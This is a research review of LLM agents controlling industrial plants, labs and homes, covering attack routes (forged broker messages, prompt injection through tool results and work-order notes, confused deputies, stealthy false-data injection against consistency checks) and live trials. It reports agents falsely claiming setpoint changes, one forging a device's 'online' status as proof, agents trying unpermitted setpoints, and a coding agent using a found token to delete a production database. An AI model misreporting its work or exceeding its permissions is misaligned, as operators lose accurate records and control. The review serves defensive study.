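Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, studied these message paths on real hardware in a home. Three agents, running on a desktop computer, a phone and a small PC, operated lights and switches and read motion sensors. The agents communicated over MQTT, a common IoT protocol, through a broker, a program that relays messages between devices. The researchers examined only the messages and excluded prompt injection.

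Researchers sent the broker a command with no sender, one with a false sender, a copy of an old command and a command aimed directly at a safety-critical channel. The broker accepted all four. In 150 timed trials, a command took about 117 milliseconds on average to produce a confirmed change in a device. No person could step in that quickly, but an automatic monitor might, because a door lock takes about half a second to move and a motorised valve takes one or two seconds.

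After a series of obviously fake messages, one agent could not tell genuine commands from forged ones and refused its real operator, who had to confirm the commands through a separate messaging app. Such a refusal might be enough for an attacker who wants to disrupt a plant. In another test, Zhan and colleagues switched off the phone's Wi-Fi, and its agent was out of contact for 35.7 seconds, during which nobody could monitor it or receive its records.

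The broker was reachable only from a private network, so an outsider would first have needed access to that network, but compromising one device on it would have been enough.

An attacker can also steer an agent through its tools. A tool's answer goes back to the model as text, which can include instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) mapped the data flows of a robot run by a hosted language model. They found that if the model calls an outside tool while it is working on an answer, the result reaches the model without passing through the operator's own software, so any checks the operator built there don't apply to it.

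### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its permissions to do something they could not do themselves. For example, a contractor may be allowed to add notes to the pump's work orders but not to buy parts. If a note leads the agent to order a bearing from the contractor's cousin, the ERP system records the purchase as made by an authorised buyer.

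The Australian guidance describes a fictional company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action carries the agent's identity. In another scenario, an insider openly asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

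Forged sensor data can also turn an agent into a confused deputy. In a plant, the PLC may be well protected while the vibration sensor reports through a cheap wireless gateway. If an agent reads from the gateway and has write access to the PLC, an attacker who can get into only the gateway could stop the pump by forging vibration readings. Without the agent, that attacker couldn't stop it. The added risk therefore depends heavily on how much easier it is to reach the agent's inputs than the equipment. On Dorzhiev's robot, both were equally easy to reach, so the language model made the attack easier to hide but didn't let the attacker do anything new.

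One remedy is to check, for each action, that both the agent and the person behind the request are allowed to do it. This would have protected the firewall logs. It doesn't stop forged readings, because a sensor reading, such as a vibration of 6 millimetres per second, has no requester whose permissions can be checked.

### From robots and simulations to plants

None of these experiments took place in an industrial plant. A program generated Dorzhiev's forged scans, with no live scanner involved. In the kitchen tests, Nagaraja and colleagues inserted the planted text directly into the robots' observations, so no camera could misread it, and they call their success rates an upper bound. Zhan and colleagues used real devices, but the most harmful thing they could do was switch off someone's lights.

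The attack mechanisms carry over to industrial plants much better than the success rates do. Software that turns numbers into sentences will turn a false number into a false sentence anywhere, and a message broker that doesn't check senders is no safer in a factory. Success rates depend on the model and the wording of the attack. Across the five models in Dorzhiev's study, the success rate for the same text ranged from 0% to 100%.

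The plant is harder to attack than the robot in some ways. The robot acted on each new scan, but bearings wear slowly, so an attacker has to keep forged readings consistent with a long record. A sudden jump is easier to question. The pump's PLC can also reject a command, whereas the robot's software turned the model's answer directly into movement.

Other differences favour the attacker. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) explains that many attempts to make robots misbehave fail because the model writes commands the robot can't execute. An agent with four ready-made tools has little of this accidental protection, because a call to stop the pump is valid whatever the reason.

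The robot tests also reveal little about how much damage a wrong action would do, because their success rates are averaged over near-identical runs. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, point out that the same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another. Stopping the pump hardly matters while a standby pump is available, but it matters a great deal when the standby is dismantled for maintenance. An attacker who can read the maintenance schedule can time the attack for that day.

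### How active attackers are now

Attacks on industrial systems are frequent and already include falsified data. According to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026, updated July), hackers have disrupted PLCs in US water, energy and government facilities since at least March. They altered the data on operators' screens and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without warning. The NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026) describes attackers who use AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools, probably to prepare for later disruption.

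Attackers targeted more than 100 US water systems in July 2026, leading to boil-water notices and manual operation, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. On 5 November, US agencies warned that attackers were targeting refrigeration systems worldwide and could keep operators from seeing current temperatures, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* covers the most recent warning, issued on 5 December, about AI-enabled intrusions into critical infrastructure and government more generally.

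These warnings concern attacks on controllers, displays and networks, not on AI agents. But an agent that took its data from the same system as a falsified operator screen could easily receive the same false values. Attackers often have easier options than deceiving a language model. TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* reports that 791 controllers of a single model were still accessible online on 17 November.

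### Defences and their limits

No single defence covers all of these routes.

| Attack | Signed messages | Filter for instructions | Independent measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider forges a reading on its way to the agent | Stop it | No effect | Usually reveals it |
| A compromised gateway forges readings | No effect if the gateway holds the keys | No effect | Reveals it if the second reading takes another path |
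| Someone hides an order in a work-order note | No effect if they may write notes | Catches some | Helps only if the note makes a claim about the machine |
| An authorised person writes a false fact in a note | No effect | Rarely helps | Reveals it if someone can measure the fact |

A sender can sign a message with a short code calculated from the message and a secret key shared with the receiver, who repeats the calculation to check the code. An attacker without the key can't produce a matching code but could still record a genuine command and send it again, so each message also needs a number that the receiver accepts only once. Zhan and colleagues call for both measures, along with lists of who may publish to which channel, and observed none of the three in the open-source agent frameworks they used. Dorzhiev's robot software has an optional security mode that would have blocked the forged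 scans.

A signature proves who sent a reading and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the reading is true. If the miscalibrated sensor on the Lion Air aircraft had signed its readings, the signatures would have been valid and the angles still wrong. Many older industrial sensors send only an electrical current, so the gateway is the first device that can sign their readings, and an attacker who controls it can sign forged ones.

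Separating data from instructions reduces the opportunities for prompt injection. If the agent needs only a number from a tool, software can reject anything that isn't a number, and it can check device names against the plant's equipment list. Technicians' notes are harder to restrict because free text is what makes them useful. Output formats offer limited protection. Watson and colleagues explicitly forbade extra fields in theirs, yet attempts to make the models break the format still succeeded in 61% to 71% of trials, depending on the task. Ordinary software could have rejected those outputs afterwards, but it would have accepted a false fact in the correct field.

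The remaining defense is to compare the data with other evidence, which Watson and colleagues recommend against falsified facts. A second sensor helps catch accidental errors if it fails independently of the first, but it helps against an attacker only if the attacker can't control it too. Someone who controls both sensors can make them agree.

A short calculation shows how completely this can defeat a consistency check. Suppose a plant's measurements z depend on its true state x through a linear model, z = Hx plus noise. Software finds the estimate x̂ that fits the measurements best and raises an alarm if the mismatch z − Hx̂ is large. An attacker who knows H picks any false change c and adds Hc to the measurements. The estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the new mismatch is

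(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The mismatch is exactly the same as before the attack, so a more sensitive alarm would not help. Protecting some of the sensors does help, because the attacker must then keep the mismatch the same by changing only the unprotected readings. This is impossible if the protected sensors are enough to determine the system's state by themselves.

The same principle applies to pumps, although they are not linear. Suppose an attacker slows a pump to 1,200 revolutions per minute but reports 1,500 to the agent. To match the false speed under the affinity laws, the attacker must also inflate the flow reading by 25%, the pressure reading by about 56% and the power reading by about 95%. If the power reading comes from an electricity meter on a separate network, it will show about half the expected value and expose the forgery.

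The vibration reading is harder to protect this way because no simple law links it to the other measurements. Bearing temperature may rise only late in a failure. A technician can take an independent reading with a handheld meter, but it is only as recent as the last visit.

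## What happened when agents were tested on industrial tasks and real equipment?

Few researchers have let an LLM agent change settings on real industrial equipment and published the results in detail. Joo and Kim did so in October 2026 at the South Korean air-drying plant mentioned earlier. Most other tests use simulated equipment or old records, although some scientific facilities now run agents on working instruments.

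### The dry-room plant and its past incidents

The plant supplies a test chamber with very dry air, like that used in industrial dry rooms. A rotor containing a drying agent removes moisture until the air's frost point is near −40°C. About two-thirds of this air passes through a unit that cools, heats or humidifies it on its way to the chamber. Electric heaters heat the rest to about 130°C, and this hot air drives the moisture out of the rotor. A PLC controls the machines, which are commercial models, and several research groups use the plant every day.

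Before giving agents any control, Joo and Kim tested them on nine tasks replayed from the plant's records. In five, the agent had to interpret a snapshot of the plant's display, such as one showing a humidity reading whose label suggests the wrong location. In the other four, it had to diagnose a past incident. Each task contained a trap, a plausible but wrong interpretation of the data. In one incident, for example, the drying unit's own automatic control had stopped it twice outside its schedule, which looked like a fault.

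Four open-weight models with 9 billion to about 750 billion parameters took the test. When they received only PLC addresses and raw numbers, they avoided the main trap in about 6% of trials. Adding names and units raised this to 60.5%, and adding a written description of the plant raised it to 80.2%. The description was about 45,000 characters long and covered each sensor's known faults, how the machines affect each other, and lessons from some past incidents.

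The last improvement came mostly from tasks whose answers were in the description. In three such tasks, the avoidance rate rose by 45 to 70 percentage points. In four others, the models already avoided the trap every time. The remaining two depended on lessons missing from the description, and the rate rose by 13 points in one and fell by 3 in the other. So the description helped agents with problems that the operators had already understood, with little sign that it helped with new ones. The test had only nine tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from 3 to 38 points.

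Agents rarely looked up information that wasn't given to them. When Joo and Kim replaced the description with a search tool over the plant's documents, the agents used the tool in only 21 of 108 trials, and their average score fell from 0.78 to 0.60, where 1 is roughly full marks. In one past incident, a humidity reading stuck at 0% had set off a chain of shutdowns. Agents earned full marks for identifying this trigger when the lesson was in their prompt, but only a third of the marks when it was in a journal they could search.

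The same could easily happen with the pump. A technician's old note about a loose coupling, stored in the maintenance system, may be useless unless ordinary software adds it to the agent's prompt. A larger model may not solve the problem either, since the 9-billion-parameter model scored higher with the description than the largest model did without it.

### Fourteen live runs

Joo and Kim then let agents change one setpoint per run on the working plant. In eight runs, the goal was to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber to between −24°C and −21°C, and the agent could change a humidity setpoint between 3% and 7%. In six runs, the goal was to warm the chamber by 0.6°C, and the agent could change the temperature of the supply air between 15°C and 21°C. Nobody told the agent which setpoint it could change or by how much, so it had to learn this from refusals.

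Every command went through a safety layer, a piece of ordinary software that was the same in every run. It made these checks in order:

1. Is the setpoint on the list allowed for this run?
2. Is the new value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person changed anything at the plant recently?
4. Does the change respect the plant's limits on absolute values, step size, total change per hour and over the run, and waiting time between changes?

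If a command passed, the software wrote the value to the plant and read it back. It logged every command, accepted or refused. A separate program stopped the run after five refusals in a row and restored the original setpoint at the end.

The agents reached the target band in 12 of 14 runs. They succeeded in all eight dew point runs, 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command, and in four of the six chamber temperature runs, after about an hour. In the two failed runs, the chamber started unusually warm from other users' experiments, and Joo and Kim could not tell whether the target was reachable.

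The safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen were for a setpoint that was not allowed in the run (the chilled-water temperature 11 times, the drying rotor three times and a fan once). Nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step.

The 41% refusal rate is high, but keeping the limits secret from the agent made refusals more likely. The task's design may also explain some of the nine commands that exceeded the total limit. That limit allowed the chamber to warm by only about 0.5°C, which was enough to enter the target band but less than the 0.6°C the agent was told to aim for.

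The requests to change the chilled water are more worrying because they were reasonable. According to the plant's description, operators should adjust the chilled water together with the supply air. Agents applied this knowledge and tried to change equipment they had no permission to change, and without the safety layer their commands would have reached the controller. The pump's agent might similarly slow CW-2 and then try to speed up CW-3 to make up the lost flow. That could be sound engineering, but CW-3 may have a problem that the agent can't see.

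These results are stronger evidence about the limits placed on the agents than about the agents' judgement. The agents could change only one setpoint within a narrow range, so even a badly mistaken agent could have done little harm. Joo and Kim report no damage, but 14 runs without damage are compatible with a true damage rate of up to about 19% per run, and 12 successes in 14 runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 57% to 98%. No person changed the plant during a run, so the check for recent human changes was never tested on a conflict. Most runs used one open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at a single plant. The study also had no comparison runs by a human operator or an ordinary control program, either of which might have reached the same targets.

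### Reports of changes that never happened

In at least four of the 14 runs, agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. In one temperature run, the agent sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes. During that time it reported five changes, and for four of them it claimed to have read a value back from the plant. Twice it saw that the setpoint had not moved and blamed the plant.

Only two runs missed their target, so at least two of the runs with false reports met it. Checking only whether the air reached the right temperature or dew point would not have revealed the false reports in those runs.

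Joo and Kim also had two language models check the agents' factual claims against the evidence available in the same turn. When the agents ran on GLM-5.2, 24% to 68% of the claims in each run had no support. When they ran on GPT-5.6-sol, which read the plant's data in every turn, 4% to 19% had none. An unsupported claim may still be true, since the agent could have remembered a reading from an earlier turn. GPT-5.6-sol was also one of the two models that checked the claims, but both models produced closely matching figures for each run.

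Unsupported claims seemed less common when the supervising program put current readings into every prompt and prompted the agent again whenever it answered without calling a tool. In the two runs where it did this, 31% to 38% of claims lacked support, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs where it did not. However, those two runs were shorter.

A false report can do harm even when no command reaches the machine. If the pump's agent reports that it has slowed the pump to 1,200 revolutions per minute but leaves it at 1,500, a technician may decide that the bearing can wait another week. The safety layer's log would show no such command. Joo and Kim recommend using that log, not the agent's account, as the record of what happened.

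An agent can also corrupt the data that someone would use to check its report. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, had agents restore a simulated home after a power cut. When a smart plug would not reconnect, one agent, running GPT-5-mini, sent a message that set the plug's status to "online" and later used that status as proof that the plug worked. Any other software that read the status would have been misled too. The agent could do this because it had write access to the channel that devices use to report their condition, and an operator can withhold that access.

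### AssetOpsBench and what its scores measure

AssetOpsBench, IBM's test environment for maintenance agents, covers the work that comes before a repair. Its original version has 141 scenarios, of which 99 need one specialist agent and 42 need several. The agents use databases to answer questions in a simulated environment, so a wrong answer does not affect a real machine.

In one scenario, an agent is asked to forecast a chiller's energy use for the coming week. The chiller had been switched off, so its recorded power is zero for the preceding days. The correct response is to say that the data can't support a forecast, and an agent that produces a plausible number fails. The pump's agent would need the same caution with a vibration reading of zero.

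A separate language model scores each attempt against an expert's description of a good answer, judging whether the agent completed the task, retrieved the right data and verified its result. Patel and colleagues compared these judgements with those of four experts on 40 tasks and found fairly good agreement. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites a later, less favourable comparison from a related benchmark. Reliability was 0.61 with an LLM judge, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while human experts reached 0.74 to 0.82 on the same 30 scenarios.

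The best model in the original tests, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks. The tests used models from 2025, so that figure is a poor guide to current ones, but the kinds of failure are still informative. Across 881 recorded attempts, Patel and colleagues counted 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed and 160 in which it recovered badly from an error. Both would be serious in a maintenance system. Agents also often failed to ask for clarification. When the researchers let specialist agents ask the coordinating agent questions, one model's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%.

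Work orders were especially hard for smaller models. One completed 2 of 36 work-order tasks but 15 of 20 tasks that required looking up sensor data. Another completed 7 and 12, respectively. A small model that reads a pump's vibration correctly may therefore still be unfit to open a work order about it.

Newer results suggest that much of the difficulty lies in how agents get their data. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, traced many failures to invented equipment names, miscounted events and fabricated readings. They moved the same data into a database that stores the links between machines, sensors and failures. The model then only had to write a query, and the database did the searching and counting. GPT-4's score rose from 65% to between 82% and 83% on an earlier version of the benchmark with 139 scenarios.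 GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored about the same with this database, so the gain probably came from the database rather than a better model.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's company develops the database, so an independent test would be useful. They also wrote a program that used no language model and passed 99% of the scenarios, but they had tailored its rules to the benchmark, and 53 of its 139 answers did not draw on the database. Even so, the result supports a cautious design for the pump, in which ordinary software counts past failures and looks up part numbers wherever it can.

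A competition in late 2025 tested whether a high score carries over to unfamiliar equipment. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses entries from 149 registered teams, all required to use the same model, Llama 3 70B. Teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then tested the best entries on 11 hidden scenarios with new types of equipment. In the part about carrying out a plan, the correlation between public and hidden scores was −0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero. The team with the highest public score fell from 73% to 45%, while two teams rose from 45% to 64%.

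Chance explains some of this. With 11 scenarios, each counts for about 9 percentage points, and the score of an agent that passes 60% of scenarios in the long run would have a standard error of about 15 points. Only 13 teams had scores on both sets. The competition doesn't prove that public scores are useless, but a plant manager would be unwise to choose an agent because it ranked first on so few scenarios. The best entries in that part mainly used better ways to choose between responses, clean them up and fall back when something failed, rather than new arrangements of agents.

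The benchmark has since grown. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru count 467 scenarios in the current release, 17 of them about hydraulic pumps, and *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (2026) adds electrical transformers. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) tests more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, on equipment-health tasks. The strongest agent in that study averaged 32 minutes and 2.8 million tokens per run.

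These scores are not accident rates. A scenario counts the same whether a mistake would waste ten minutes or shut down a factory. Two agents that each get 5% of their decisions wrong would have the same score, even if one opens needless work orders and the other stops the only working cooling pump. The scenarios also don't test what an agent does after software refuses its command, which was a large part of the dry-room runs.

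### Particle accelerators and automated laboratories

Scientific facilities have published some of the fullest accounts of agents on working equipment. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at the Advanced Photon Source, a particle accelerator near Chicago that supplies X-rays to many experiment stations, called beamlines. At one beamline, a scientist asked an agent for a detailed scan around the centre of a boundary in a sample. The agent found the boundary in earlier images, calculated the coordinates and sent a single scan command.

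The facility is stricter with the accelerator because every beamline depends on it. Agents there mostly read data. One counted how often each beam-position monitor had failed over two years, so that staff could repair the worst ones first. Another searched for the cause of an unwanted 60-hertz movement in the beam and found one magnet power supply that stood out, which staff now plan to inspect. This resembles the pump's agent opening a work order, in that the agent narrows the search and a person looks at the equipment. When agents act on the accelerator, they currently run established measurement procedures, and software restricts their commands to listed channels.

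Du and colleagues recommend treating an agent as a "fallible operator" and enforcing physical limits outside the agent. They also describe gaps in their own controls. At beamlines that use a common command queue, the queue rejects an agent's command to move equipment during a scan, but it can't detect a person moving the same equipment without using the queue. The tool that connects agents to the queue doesn't require human confirmation. If the software running the agent doesn't require it either, the equipment moves without review.

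This separation seems practical, because the facility's staff have replaced models and agent software several times without changing the instrument-control code. Du and colleagues' account is good evidence that agents can be useful under tight restrictions, but weak evidence about how often the restrictions prevent harm, because it gives no error rates or counts of refused commands. *Lightfall* (2026) describes a control platform for similar X-ray facilities that uses the same separation. The platform leaves protection of people and hardware to device controllers and independent safety systems, and the paper says the platform's own permission checks are "not a primary safety mechanism".

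In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) gave an agent access to a Toronto laboratory's instrument for separating the chemicals in a sample and identifying them by mass. Researchers had prepared 28 small reactions to find out which conditions produced the most dye. They approved the measurement method, the samples and a maximum number of injections, then switched on the agent's permission to act. The agent chose the order of the measurements, interpreted the results and decided which samples to repeat.

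For 8 hours and 27 minutes no researcher sent a message, and the agent submitted 13 measurements and analysed 16 results. By the end, 26 of the 28 samples had produced usable data, and the agent had flagged the other two as possible failed transfers. Software refused or deferred 12 requests:

| Reason for refusal | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The sample was already in the queue | 3 |
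| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The experiment already had a set of limits | 2 |
| Nobody had yet enabled the agent to act | 1 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

In Toronto, checks refused 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, a far lower rate than the 25 of 61 refused in the dry room, but the Toronto total also includes calls that only read or analysed data. Ten of the refusals were for measurement requests. The agent successfully submitted 31 other measurement requests, so roughly a quarter of its attempts failed a check. Most of these refusals prevented wasted instrument time. Only one, made before anybody had enabled the agent, was clearly about whether it had the authority to act.

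The weakest point was a human change to the limits. About 20 minutes after approving a maximum of 20 injections, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the maximum to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved limit, so the new number went straight into the database without passing the approval step. The change was deliberate and proved unnecessary, because the campaign used exactly 20 injections, but a mistaken change could have skipped approval in the same way.

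Liu and colleagues did not test the emergency stop or the ordinary stop button during the campaign. Their software checks only whether a request is permitted, not whether the chemistry is hazardous. After the main campaign, one of the software's checks blocked the agent when it tried to repeat a measurement while someone was operating the instrument directly, a conflict that never arose in the dry room.

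Later simulations with the same data suggested that a limit can change an agent's strategy as well as cap its actions. With a tight limit on injections, the agent usually measured the best sample on about its seventh attempt. With enough injections for every sample, it worked through the plate in order and measured the best one on its 21st attempt. Liu and colleagues ran the generous limit only once, so the difference may be due to chance. If the effect is real, a monthly cap on the pump agent's work orders could change which faults it reports, and the plant should test for that before setting a cap.

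### Factories, buildings and power grids

Field results from factories are harder to find. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026), a study from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, tested agents on nine production problems in a simulated six-module factory. Some problems included hardware that failed without raising an alarm. The agents showed some ability to diagnose faults without programmed rules for handling failures. This is an advantage over a fixed control program, but it has so far been shown only in simulation.

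Tests of controller tuning have similar limits. In *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026), language models chose settings for conventional controllers on 200 simulated processes. The larger, hosted models eventually succeeded in 75% to 89% of the simpler cases and 77% to 79% of the more complex ones. The paper says its benchmark "does not establish plant readiness", because it left out measurement noise, the physical limits of actuators and delays in real operation.

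More has been published on buildings, but little of it comes from sustained use. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of heating, ventilation and air conditioning published up to March 2026. Only four had reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained operation. The reviewers judged three studies ready for industry to adopt in the near term and none ready now. They cite a model whose accuracy at diagnosing faults on one benchmark rose from 29.5% to nearly 100% after extra training, but the model needed separate training for other types of equipment.

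*ThermoLLM* (2026) is more optimistic and calls LLM control of buildings "already highly feasible". It cites a trial in a real office that used 47.9% less energy than the baseline and reduced dissatisfaction with comfort by 26.3%. This result is compatible with the reviewers' caution, because the trial shows that an LLM can choose useful temperatures but doesn't show what happens over several years of sensor replacements, renovations and staff changes.

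Power-grid operators are at an earlier stage. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) uses agents to run the studies that operators rely on to check whether a network can withstand failures. The agents do analysis and do not switch equipment, yet the paper describes deployment at real transmission operators as challenging.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested nine models before, during and after power cuts in a simulated home, using real home-automation software but simulated devices. After the power returned, the two best models repaired 96% and 94% of the faulty devices, while the worst repaired 20%. Good average results did not rule out bad individual decisions. Before one power cut, an agent switched off a fridge that the software had labelled as critical.

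The researchers also used software to rewrite the agents' instructions to try to improve their performance. With the new instructions, Qwen3.8-27B had more charge left in the electric car's battery when the power came back, 28% instead of 20%. But it met 62% of critical electricity demand during the power cut, down from 84%. Its repair rate stayed at 94%, so someone who checked only that number would have missed the drop.

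## How much of the risk is unmanaged, and what incidents are on record?

The teams at the dry-room plant, the accelerator and the Toronto laboratory knew which agents they were running and what those agents could change. In an unmanaged deployment, nobody knows this, and the agent runs without an inventory entry, a named owner, restricted permissions or a usable record of its actions.

To estimate how much harm agents do across an industry, one would need four numbers: how many agents have write access (N), how many actions each takes in a year (a), what share of those actions would do harm if they went through (p), and what share of the harmful ones the controls miss (m). The expected number of harmful events per year is then

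N × a × p × m

Suppose 100 plants each have an agent like the pump's, each agent takes 500 actions a year, 1% of those would do harm, and the controls miss one harmful action in 20. That makes 25 harmful events a year, or 500 without controls. How much harm each event does depends on what the agent can write to.

Recent surveys offer rough figures for N and some indirect evidence about m. They offer almost nothing on a or p.

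### How many agents can change something?

The most direct figures come from a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the AI deployments already in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents were unsure whether another 26% could do so.

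The unsure group is arguably the most worrying, because if nobody at a plant knows whether its AI can write to the controllers, that access can't have been restricted on purpose. Some of those respondents, though, may work in a different department from the person who knows.

If the same shares applied to the pilots, about one organisation in ten would have AI that can write to its control systems, and another one in ten would not know. This estimate is rough because the 26% is a share of deployments and the 37% is a share of organisations. "AI" also includes predictive models and optimisation software, so the number of LLM agents is probably much smaller. Help Net Security gives neither the sample size nor the exact questions. According to SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), the survey had a sponsor, and a marketing director from OPSWAT, a security vendor, was due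 to present the results with the survey's author.

Cisco and Sapio Research surveyed more than 1,000 OT decision-makers in 19 countries and found wider use. RCR Wireless (2026) reports that 61% of the organisations run AI in live operations, though only 20% call their deployments mature. The gap between 61% and 37% may come from differing definitions. A camera that spots badly fitted bottle caps counts as AI in live operations, but it can't change a setpoint. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells network equipment and 97% of respondents expected AI to increase their need for connectivity.

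Takepoint Research, an analyst firm, asked specifically about agents, which it defined as "AI that can take actions without step-by-step human instruction". Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that 5.0% of respondents had agents in production and 16.2% had a pilot or proof of concept. The question covered only OT security functions, such as detecting intruders, so these figures would not include the pump's agent. A security agent can still affect the pump, for example by cutting a suspicious gateway off the network and stopping the vibration readings.

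### What is known about controls, ownership and records?

Only 11.9% of the organisations Takepoint surveyed had formally mapped and reviewed which AI-driven decisions could directly influence physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operations. Just over a third had controls to protect their AI tools from manipulation, and 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them.

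The other 88% don't necessarily have unmanaged agents. A plant without AI has nothing to map, and only 7.9% of respondents had deployed AI for more than one security function. Respondents chose to fill in an anonymous online form, and Nozomi's announcement doesn't include the number of respondents. Takepoint Research promised "No vendor agenda" on the form, titled *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026*, but two security vendors, Nozomi and BlastWave, sponsored the survey. The form also included questions about AI policies for industrial sites and human-in-the-loop protocols. The answers would be useful for judging governance, but the announcement omits them.

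There is better evidence about inventories and logs for remote access than for AI. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a SANS survey of 330 professionals that the software company Acronis sponsored, found that 31% had no formal central inventory of the remote connections into their industrial systems. At most 13% had fully introduced session recording, which lets someone replay what a remote user did. A cloud-based agent reaches the plant through the same kind of connection, so a company that can't list its connections is unlikely to have a complete list of the agents using them.

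Ownership is a particular problem because an agent like the one for the pump works across departments. IT usually owns the ERP system, and the plant's engineers own the PLC. TechInformed reports that 43% of respondents to the Cisco survey described limited or no cooperation between IT and OT. SANS found a similar gap between suppliers. A typical setup combines an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and none of these suppliers documents whether the combined system can send commands to the controllers.

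### IBM's 97%

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* draws on Ponemon Institute research into 600 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach. IBM (2025) announced that 13% of them reported breaches of AI models or applications, and that 97% of this smaller group lacked proper AI access controls. The much-quoted 97% therefore refers to about 76 of 78 organisations, not to companies in general. A further 8% of the full sample didn't know whether anyone had breached their AI, according to Help Net Security's *Average global data breach cost now $4.44 million*.

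The figure also can't show how much access controls help, because that depends on how many organisations *without* an AI breach lacked them too. Among those with a breach, the odds of lacking controls were 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1. Dividing this by the odds in the comparison group shows how much higher the odds of a breach are without controls:

| Share of other organisations that also lack controls | Odds of an AI breach without controls, compared with having them |
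|---|---|
| 50% | 32 times as high |
| 80% | 8 times as high |
| 90% | 3.6 times as high |
| 97% | The same |

Access controls probably help, but the reasons to think so come from outside this survey. The 97% figure is consistent with anything from no benefit to a very large one.

The figure describes attacks at the enterprise level, not in factories. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* acknowledges where the attacks took place, though it quotes the figure as a warning to manufacturers.

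In IBM's 2026 edition, the share of companies with AI security breaches that lacked basic access controls fell to 92%, according to Joos (2026), *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*. If the number of companies with such breaches was about as small as the year before, the fall could easily be chance. TechCentral.ie's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks* reports that "shadow AI", the use of AI without an employer's approval or oversight, played a part in 43% of security incidents, more than double the previous share. It also reports that over two-thirds of organisations had no processes to limit shadow AI. The 2026 sample was 602 organisations in 17 industries and, as before, included only organisations that had had a breach.

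### Could a plant manage without its automation?

The harm an unmanaged agent can do also depends on whether people can take over from it. In November 2026 a US industry coalition warned that only 15% of organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, as The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. The figure comes from another SANS survey, in which 696 practitioners rated whether their critical processes could sustain safe production by hand, without central control systems, for that long.

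The other answers make the result less stark. According to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026), 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not know, which leaves about 11% for every other answer. The survey therefore shows more uncertainty than proven incapacity. A smaller group of security chiefs was far more confident. All expected their plants to keep running if attackers compromised all of IT, though that is an easier test than losing central control.

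Switching off the pump's agent would be easier still, because the PLC and the operators' screens would keep working. Finding someone to monitor the vibration instead would be harder. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that a third of the organisations in the SANS survey were deploying AI or automation to cope with possible staff shortages. A plant that used an agent instead of hiring a technician would have nobody to take over the monitoring.

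### The incident record

The best-documented failures of deployed agents come from ordinary IT. In April 2026 an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. PocketOS founder Jer Crane said the agent was doing a routine task when it ran into mismatched credentials. It found an access token stored elsewhere in the system and used it to make the deletion. The token had unrestricted permissions and the deletion required no confirmation, according to The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'*.

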